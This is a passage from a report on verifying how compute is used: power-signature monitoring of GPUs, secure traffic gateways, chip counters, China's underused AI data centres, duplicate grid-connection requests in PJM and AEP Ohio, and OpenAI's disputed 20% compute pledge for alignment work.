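| Training disguised in five ways | 5.3 | Prohibited |
| Non-AI work | 2.4 | Undeclared |

Kimpson calls the method a signature check:

1. The verifier records the GPU while it does each kind of declared work.
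2. Software splits the recordings into five-second windows and describes each one with 25 numbers, such as how the variation in current spreads across frequencies.
3. A model learns what declared work looks like from these numbers alone. It sees no examples of training.
4. The verifier sets a threshold that 5% of windows from separate recordings of declared work exceed.
5. During monitoring, an alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

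The check almost always detected false declarations. At least 99.9% of windows with prohibited training exceeded the threshold, including training in all five disguises. In one continuous test, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, between periods of declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically within 3 seconds, though Kimpson counted as detected the 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on. During undeclared non-AI work, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. The alarm doesn't reveal what the undeclared work is, because training and non-AI work received similar scores.

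Kimpson recorded one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, during the 8.35 hours of idle time. At that rate, a block of 4,096 idle GPUs, each with its own sensor, would send the allocator about 490 false alarms an hour. The allocator could ignore isolated alarms, since a real job would set off many sensors together, but Kimpson didn't test several GPUs at once. The evidence for inference is weaker, because no alarms in 28 minutes is compatible with as many as six an hour.

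Kimpson's results suggest that this kind of sensor could check whether a chip is idle. In one trial, the verifier's recordings contained only text generation, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, so idle current looks very different from text generation on this GPU. But idle current was less consistent from day to day. The full check wrongly flagged 0.1% of idle windows on one day and 9% on the next. Kimpson also warns that high-frequency noise may have distorted the idle readings, so another instrument could give different results.

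The evidence is weaker on whether a busy block is doing the declared work. In the tests, the declared work was always idle time or inference, whereas an applicant for frontier compute would often declare training. Kimpson didn't test whether the check can distinguish one training run from another. The check also responded the same way to a run that discarded every model update as to one that kept them, so it can't show that training produced anything.

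### When the reference recording is wrong

The check depends on recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference. If the reference has no recordings of one kind of declared work, the monitor sounds an alarm whenever that work runs. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the verifier can tell that something is wrong.

Silent failures are more dangerous. In one trial, the model had not been trained on idle time, but the recordings used to set the threshold included it. This raised the threshold so much that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes, and it raised no alarms during declared work. A similar failure can occur if the operator runs training while the verifier records the reference.

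Kimpson proposes that the verifier control the recording session, repeat it on several days and test the finished monitor with work it knows to be prohibited. Repeating the session matters because a monitor using a reference from four minutes of one run wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Testing with known training exposed the monitor that missed the 188 episodes, because it flagged 0.17% of the training windows while a sound monitor flagged them all. This test can miss subtler faults, so the test work should resemble whatever the verifier is most worried about.

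Sharing one classifier between sites worked badly here, though it would avoid the need to make a reference for each site. Kimpson applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to the new recordings. One labelled every window of prompt reading as training, and the other completely missed one of the disguised runs.

A small group of researchers produced all this evidence. Kimpson was the lead author of three of the four studies, and both experiments that measured current used an H200 hosted by the engineering company Amodo Design. Independent teams would need to repeat the experiments on other chips, and on many chips together, before an allocator could rely on the accuracy figures.

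### Recording traffic at the cluster's edge

Cankaya's treaty design in the previous section relies on devices that record what enters and leaves a cluster. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify such a device, which they call a Secure Gateway Device. It works in three steps:

1. Every data cable between the cluster and the outside world passes through a gateway.
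2. The gateway evens out the timing of messages and overwrites the parts of their headers that a sender could use to hide a signal.
3. It computes hashes of the messages' contents and sends only these fingerprints to the verifier. The prover stores the contents, which the verifier can later sample and re-run as in the earlier design.

Optical splitters, which divide a light signal without electronics, give each side its own copy of what passes through, so neither has to trust a processor that the other controls. The prover can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody changed them. When the gateway needs random numbers, each party commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two. The scheme fails if the cluster has another connection to the outside, so somebody still has to watch the building.

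Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs serving customers at full speed. The cluster would send out 200 million tokens a second, each wrapped in about 200 bytes of data. Over a year, the verifier would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes and the prover 1,260 petabytes of contents (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). They estimate that hard drives for the contents would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The storage estimate is deliberately high, and better data formats could cut it a hundredfold or more. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, but they haven't yet tested the design in hardware.

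The gateway is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the cluster unnoticed. It doesn't stop anyone from running that work, and it doesn't cover work whose results stay inside the cluster. It also can't close every hidden route. In the worst case, the text that a 200,000-GPU cluster generates could still carry about 40 megabits of hidden data a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

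According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network, and outside traffic is modest and intermittent. A block in the middle of a training run could therefore look idle from its gateway traffic.

Traffic is better evidence when an applicant says its chips are full of customers' requests. On the same assumptions, 4,096 GPUs would send out about 1.6 gigabytes a second. Efficient formats could shrink this so much that an allocator should question only a very large shortfall, such as almost no traffic. The allocator could ask the applicant's network provider for the volume of traffic without any hashes. Re-running the contents behind sampled hashes would also show that the chips generated those answers, but not that any customer needed them.

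### Heat and satellite images

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and Ansari reports that remote infrared imaging can reveal undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* treats power monitoring as a complement to satellite and aerial images, because a site that looks like an ordinary building may still use an unusual amount of electricity. A utility can see a 10-megawatt load, but other large customers use as much, so the size of the load alone doesn't identify an AI site. Power monitoring also needs the utility's cooperation, and a site with its own generators may not appear in the utility's records.

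These methods could help an allocator confirm that a building exists and is operating. They can't identify which chips are busy, and they are poorly suited to finding spare capacity that an applicant is hiding, because idle chips give off less heat and are harder to detect from above. On the A100 figures, the 2,796 chips in the earlier example would give off about 1.3 megawatts of heat at full load but only about 270 kilowatts when idle.

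### Chip counters and a shared observatory

Nvidia's chips already report their power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and data transfers, so reading these counters takes almost no extra resources. Ansari describes classifiers that used such signals from cooperative clusters to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Gargiulo and Kulp discuss a later study in which Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari read the counters once a second and identified training with 98.2% accuracy, though detection fell to 42.6% against the hardest disguise.

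The more basic weakness is that the holder controls the software that reports the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that a holder could invent the values or replay old ones, and that no improvement to the classifier would detect this. An outside sensor avoids this problem, but somebody has to install it and keep it secure. For chips in a commercial cloud, an allocator can ask the cloud company for the readings, as it can for billing records.

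A draft proposal for an Open Compute Verification Observatory would begin with the counters despite this weakness. Publicly funded clusters would publish their readings and label what each job was, so researchers could test methods on real work at a realistic scale. The suggested starting point is Alps, a Swiss machine with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips on which a national project trains an open language model called Apertus. Network recording, outside power sensors and hardware attestation would come later.

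The proposal is modelled on a volunteer effort to track navigation satellites. When Europe's Galileo satellites stopped working for about a week in July 2019, the public had no independent way to see what was happening. Within about two months, volunteers had built a network of receivers that tracked the satellites and published the results. The proposal acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because satellites broadcast their signals to everyone, whereas GPU readings stay inside the data centre unless the operator releases them.

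The proposal acknowledges that holders can manipulate, forge or replay counters, and that most volunteers would be operators nobody worries about. A company might also join a voluntary scheme and present that as sufficient oversight. These objections are serious for a treaty but matter less to an allocator that runs its own public machine, because the allocator reads the counters itself and the award holder cannot rewrite them.

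Counters on that machine can show whether a reserved GPU is idle, if the operator reads more than the standard utilisation figure. To judge whether a busy GPU is doing the declared work, a reviewer needs examples for comparison, which the observatory could supply. With labelled readings from dozens of similar training runs, the reviewer could see whether the earlier team's 44% streaming-multiprocessor activity was poor. Persuading operators to share such readings may be the harder part, as it was with the British job logs.

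## Three cases from China, the power grid and OpenAI

China's government can get usage data from operators more easily than British researchers could. According to HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*, a national platform in trial operation by August 2026 monitored more than 60% of the country's computing capacity. By then China had over 500 AI computing centres in use. Local governments had backed many of them based on demand forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

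### Idle centres and full ones

The building boom began in 2022, when Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme to build data centres in western regions with cheap energy to serve eastern cities. In a report carried by Malay Mail in July 2025, Reuters counted 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in computing centres in 2024, about ten times the 2023 figure. A project manager at a server supplier told Reuters that local governments and investors expected public bodies and state-owned companies to buy the capacity, and tended to build without considering real demand. Four sources put utilisation at around 20% to 30%.

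Later figures are similar, but they measure different things. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a commentary on the building boom, gives the numbers behind a widely quoted utilisation rate of 36.8%. According to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, AI centres supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours (one AI chip available for one hour) in 2025, and customers used 1.4 billion. A research institute belonging to the server maker Inspur estimates average use at about 30%.

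The 3.8 billion card-hours equal about 434,000 chips available all year. China's total AI capacity in mid-2025 was 788 EFLOPS (788 billion billion operations a second), according to Huanqiu's *算得快更要用得好 全国一体化算力网建设提速*. To supply all of that, each of the 434,000 chips would have to be nearly twice as fast as an Nvidia H100, but many Chinese centres use chips slower than the H100. The 36.8% therefore probably covers only part of the country's stock.

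Guo (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, a commentary for the business news outlet Yicai, reports that most of the largest centres, those with at least 10,000 chips, fill over 70% of their racks but have server utilisation of only 25% to 40%.

| Measure | What it compares | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy, largest centres | Racks that hold equipment, out of all racks | Over 70% |
| Card-hours, 2025 | Hours customers used, out of hours supplied | 36.8% |
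| Average GPU utilisation, 2025 | Method not stated | About 30% |
| Server utilisation, largest centres | Method not stated | 25% to 40% |

Guo contrasts the 36.8% with an expected vacancy rate of 1% in North American data centres. Vacancy measures unrented space, so a building can have no vacancy while its chips are idle. It is fairer to compare the 1% with the share of racks left empty in Chinese centres, which is still far higher, at up to 30% in the largest ones.

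Much of the idle capacity wouldn't meet an allocator's needs. Guo reports that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips run almost full, while most centres with lesser-known brands are idle. The western provinces have 32.6% of the country's AI capacity but only an estimated 11% of the demand, and some sites are too far from Shanghai to answer live requests quickly. Distance matters less for training, but CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025) says that training a large foundation model requires a high-end cluster of 10,000 chips. A remote centre with 500 chips of an unpopular brand would be too small for such training and too far away for live inference.

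Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has said that almost no card in the company's cloud servers is idle, according to 赛格大道. Even if almost every card is occupied, most of the chips' capacity could still be unused, as on Alibaba's separate internal cluster.

Local governments had reasons to build data centres even without customers. 赛格大道 explains that officials' performance targets count investment, racks and total computing power, while companies care about card-hours sold and the cost of answering requests. Energy policy adds another motive. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, argues that Beijing wants data centres in the west to absorb surplus solar and wind power. A new centre could do that by drawing electricity, even if it did little useful computing.

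### What Beijing asks before a centre goes ahead

The clearest published test is in the Chinese government's July 2024 plan for greener data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*. Under it, a city should in principle not plan new large data centres if its existing ones have been open for over a year and fill less than 50% of their racks. The plan also set a national target of 60% rack occupancy by the end of 2025.

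This test can't detect idle chips. Suppose a city fills 7,000 of its 10,000 racks and runs the servers in them at 30% utilisation. It passes with 70%, although its servers do only 21% of the computing that 10,000 full racks could do. A holder could improve its score by installing servers that nobody uses.

The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市智算中心建设导则（2025 年版）* (2025) also requires anyone proposing an AI centre to study its feasibility and to set its size, purpose, technology and intended users on a sound basis. Like the research programmes' application forms, this relies on the applicant's own account of demand.

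In early 2025, China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), began a nationwide assessment. Reuters reported that the agency tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the matter said that the agency was also setting requirements, such as a purchase agreement for the computing power and a minimum utilisation ratio. The person gave no numbers, and the agency didn't respond to Reuters.

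A purchase agreement is better evidence than a forecast because a buyer has committed money. Its value as evidence depends on who the buyer is, since a local government could have a company it owns sign for capacity the company doesn't need. Reuters' account of why the centres were built makes that a serious possibility. An allocator that accepts purchase agreements should ask who owns the buyer, what it pays if it uses nothing, and whether the buyer has signed similar agreements with other centres.

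The utilisation ratio is harder to interpret, because a centre that doesn't exist yet has no utilisation. The ratio must apply either to a forecast or to centres that are already open, and in the second case it gives the operator a reason to run pointless jobs.

Mondaq's *算力中心的MaaS服务合规进阶*, a legal overview from September 2026, explains that investors in Chinese data centres generally only have to file their projects with local officials rather than get them approved, and that the real selection happens in the energy review. A project that would use energy equivalent to at least 10,000 tonnes of coal a year has to pass a provincial review before construction starts. Reviewers look mainly at how much electricity goes to cooling and other overheads, so a well-cooled centre could do well even if it had no customers.

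Reports of tighter rules continued in 2026, with few details. In July, Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) reported a rumour that the planning agency and the industry ministry had circulated guidance limiting the kinds of data centre that local governments may build. In late September, Securities Times' *智算中心“满载”与“闲置”并存 新一轮算网建设建立风控闭环* reported that projects now need orders before approval and use outside companies as operators. If so, the purchase-agreement test had become normal practice, but the newspaper did not report how many projects had failed it.

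China's AI capacity kept growing quickly, reaching 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). In July, Chen's *Backlash vs boom* (2026) described a nationwide scramble for data centres in which towns and counties were winning investment from some major cities. In November, a newspaper run by the Communist Party's Central Party School was still warning against a rush to build and complained that many local governments had bought chips without finding customers first, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】學習時報：算力供給要避免「一哄而上」* (2026).

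Growth alone doesn't show that the tests failed, because the new centres may be the ones with customers. Reuters found over 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023, but this doesn't show that the tests worked, because state investment had grown about tenfold and there were more projects to cancel. The published utilisation figures use different measures, so they can't show whether the rules reduced idle capacity.

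### A network to sell the surplus

China is also trying to find users for the centres it already has. In its 2025 plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) called for common standards, identifiers for computing resources and platforms linking the public capacity of leading companies by 2026. By 2028, it wants nearly all public computing capacity in the country to be connected, so that users can find and use it on demand. Liu's *中国工信部解读缘何力推算力互联互通* reports that the ministry gives low utilisation as one of the problems the plan should solve. CAICT and the three state telecoms companies had already started building a trial network in May 2025.

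The ministry's platform had connected ten provincial platforms by August 2025 and all 31 by September 2026. According to UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%*, the platform's marketplace then had more than 10,000 registered business users, over 200 suppliers and some 2,000 products. An allocator needs to know how many otherwise idle chip-hours the marketplace sold. Counts of accounts and listings don't measure that, partly because a supplier could have listed chips that it would have sold anyway.

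The monitoring platform that HK01 described is a separate project. It monitored 1,129 facilities and could schedule work on 110,000 PFLOPS of capacity (1,000 PFLOPS make one EFLOPS), according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. That is about 7% of the 1.59 million PFLOPS of AI capacity China had at the end of 2025. The rest of the monitored capacity may be busy, or its owners may not have agreed to let the platform use it.

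If a centre offers the same idle chips through both platforms, both could count them as available. The identifiers in the ministry's plan could prevent this if both platforms use them and each block of chips has only one.

Technical differences also limit what the network can sell. Reuters reported that many western sites still missed the programme's target of a 20-millisecond delay, and that centres use both Nvidia and Chinese chips. Chen Yili, a deputy chief engineer at CAICT, said that users of the planned cloud service would only need to specify the computing power and network capacity they wanted. Existing users often need more control, as when Alibaba's departments ask for a particular GPU model. Guo reports that joining chips from different makers greatly reduces their efficiency. The simulated broker described earlier had an easier task because its jobs could run on either system.

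Huang reports in *《駐京專電》工信部：正開展算電協同政策研究和標準制定* that the ministry has promised to extend automated monitoring to all computing capacity and to guide building according to demand. If the monitoring covers chip activity as well as racks, the planning agency could check a city's claim of need against activity in its existing centres. That would be more informative than the 50% rack test, and neither Britain nor Canada can make such a check on chips that applicants hold elsewhere.

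### One data centre in several forecasts

American electricity planners also have to judge forecasts of need, which may count the same data centre more than once. According to War on the Rocks, a publication on security and strategy, a developer that wants one data centre may ask several utilities for a connection, or ask one utility about several sites, and then build wherever the terms are best. Each request looks genuine to the utility that receives it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets, has warned that duplicate requests can inflate expected growth in demand.

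The error costs money well before anyone builds anything. PJM Interconnection runs the electricity market for more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its capacity auctions secure power up to three years in advance, so a data centre that exists only in a forecast can increase how much power PJM tries to buy. The region had 48.5 gigawatts of planned data centres, equal to about 30% of its peak demand in the summer of 2025.

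PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the cost of the auction for 2027–28, about $16.4 billion, without any existing or forecast data-centre demand. The total fell by about $6.5 billion, or 39.6%. Forecast new demand accounted for about $6.2 billion of the fall, and data centres already in operation accounted for the rest.

The monitor removed real projects along with any false ones, so the $6.5 billion doesn't measure the cost of duplicate requests. The calculation also largely assumes that power plants would have offered the same supply either way. Price limits affected the figure too. The actual auction hit its ceiling of $333.44 per megawatt per day, and a floor stopped the recalculated price from falling further. The monitor concluded that the floor made the effect of data centres look significantly smaller.

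PJM now screens large requests for how likely each project is to go ahead and whether the same demand may appear more than once. In August 2026 it also proposed that, from the 2029–30 auction, it would leave new large customers' demand out when deciding how much power to buy, unless new supply comes with them. A developer could still exaggerate its plans, but other customers wouldn't pay for extra capacity in that auction as a result.

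### What a fee removes

After receiving data-centre requests for more than 30,000 megawatts, the utility American Electric Power (AEP) Ohio tested whether developers would pay to support their claims. It introduced a special tariff that required them to pay for formal studies, provide collateral and sign binding agreements.

| Stage | Megawatts | Share of original requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests before the tariff | Over 30,000 | 100% |
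| Still interested after having to pay for a study | About 13,000 | About 43% |
| Signed contracts under the tariff | 5,642 | About 19% |

Developers withdrew requests for more than half of the power once requesting it cost money. AEP Ohio had another 12,219 megawatts under contract before the tariff, so real demand was substantial. The table doesn't show why developers withdrew. Some may have filed the same project elsewhere, while others may have had an honest plan but no money for a study, or disliked the new terms.

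Texas wrote a similar filter into law with Senate Bill 6 in 2025. New customers that want at least 75 megawatts must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and show that they control the site, for example by owning or leasing it. They must also disclose whether they are pursuing a substantially similar request whose approval would make them change, delay or withdraw this one. Requiring site control is useful because a speculator can't cheaply lease land at ten possible locations.

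A compute application could use the disclosure question almost unchanged. Asking teams whether another approval would cause them to withdraw covers every allocator at once, unlike the British and Canadian limits on how many applications a person can lead. A false answer also gives the allocator grounds for a penalty.

Accurate figures still have to reach whoever adds up the totals. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association argues that AEP Ohio did not reduce its forecast to PJM to match the contracts, so the regional plan kept counting demand that the utility had already filtered out. AEP Ohio responds that it is updating its forecasts to include only signed contracts. Compute programmes could make the same mistake. Britain's figure of 67 million requested GPU-hours would overstate demand if any of those startups have since obtained compute elsewhere.

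### Would deposits work for compute?

Deposits are harder to use when most applications fail. Suppose a team needs one award, worth V to it, and files the same request with two programmes. Each approves a share p of applications, independently of the other. The second request helps only if the first fails and the second succeeds, which has a probability of p(1 − p). If both succeed, which has a probability of p², the team declines one award and loses a deposit D. The second request stops paying when:

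p²D ≥ p(1 − p)V, or D ≥ V(1 − p)/p

If the programmes approve 90% of applications, a deposit of 11% of the award's value is enough. If they approve 30%, it has to be 2.3 times the award's value. For 1 million reserved GPU-hours at $2 each, that is about $4.7 million, which a startup seeking free compute probably couldn't afford.

A non-refundable fee could be smaller than a deposit, at p(1 − p)V, or $420,000 in this example. But an honest team that applied once would also have to pay it, which would cut its expected gain from $600,000 to $180,000, and many teams couldn't pay in advance. Fees at this level would exclude newcomers, who already have the most trouble proving need. A deposit also wouldn't stop a team from accepting both awards and filling the second with pointless jobs.

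Disclosure and shared lists are therefore more useful than deposits for allocating scarce public compute. Deposits suit commercial reservations better, because a customer that wants thousands of chips for months can usually afford one and the provider expects to fulfil most serious requests.

Duplicate requests are easier to detect on the power grid than across compute programmes. A data centre needs a particular piece of land, and PJM receives forecasts from many utilities, so it can check whether the same project appears in more than one of them. A training run isn't tied to one site, and the public programmes, cloud companies and donors that might receive the same request don't report to a common planner. A GPU-hour that an allocator holds for a duplicate request is also lost if nobody uses it in time, whereas a grid connection that one developer abandons may serve another customer later.

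### OpenAI's 20% pledge

An outside body could at least demand documents in the Chinese and American cases, but OpenAI itself held and allocated the compute it promised to its safety researchers. In July 2023, it pledged that over the next four years it would use 20% of the compute it had secured by that date to work on aligning AI systems much more capable than people. Aligning a system means making it act as its developers intend. OpenAI gave the work to a new team that the researcher Jan Leike helped lead.

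Leike left in May 2024 and claimed the company hadn't kept the commitment, according to The Decoder. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for GPUs. Later in 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed a pledge to dedicate at least 20% of its computing resources to safety measures.

The 2023 and 2024 versions of the promise could differ greatly in size. Suppose a company had secured 100 million GPU-hours when it made the first promise, then reserved 50, 100, 200 and 400 million hours for its work over the next four years, a total of 750 million.

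| Version | Calculation | GPU-hours owed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of compute secured by July 2023, for alignment | 20% × 100 million | 20 million |
| At least 20% of all compute, for safety | 20% × 750 million | 150 million |

If the company gave its alignment researchers 20 million hours, under 3% of its total, it would keep the first promise in full and meet 13% of the second.

The second version is also broader, because safety measures can include more than alignment research. A company could count the computing it uses to test products before release or to run filters that block harmful requests, which it might have done anyway. It could reach 20% this way without giving its alignment researchers any more chips.

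The four-year period, which ends in July 2027, also makes it hard to tell early on whether the company is keeping its promise. By May 2024, about ten months into the pledge, the team in the example would have received about 4.2 million hours on an even schedule, but about 1.1 million on a schedule that grew with the company's total use. A researcher who received 1.1 million hours could reasonably complain that the company was breaking its promise, and the company could reply that most of the compute was due later.

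Outsiders couldn't settle the dispute because OpenAI held all the relevant records. They would have needed the company's contracts as of July 2023 to establish its total compute, scheduler logs to show what the alignment team reserved, and a rule for deciding which jobs counted. The physical measurements designed for treaties wouldn't help much, because a sensor might show that a chip was training a model but not whether the model was for alignment research or a commercial product.

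Former employees were the most likely source of independent evidence, and until May 2024 they had a financial reason to keep quiet. The Decoder reports that in that month OpenAI removed clauses that required employees to remain silent and let the company revoke stock options it had already granted. Even then, a former researcher could describe refused requests for compute but would be unlikely to know the company's total.

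In his 2024 statement, Altman also announced that OpenAI would give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, early access to its next frontier model. That access let outsiders examine a model but gave them no information about how the company divided its chips.

An auditor with access to ordinary scheduler logs could have checked a more precise promise. For the company in the example, that might be 20 million reserved GPU-hours by July 2027, with at least 4 million in the first year, for jobs charged to a named team. The auditor would have to confirm that the jobs were really the team's work, but wouldn't need to publish total capacity, which the company may want to keep from competitors.
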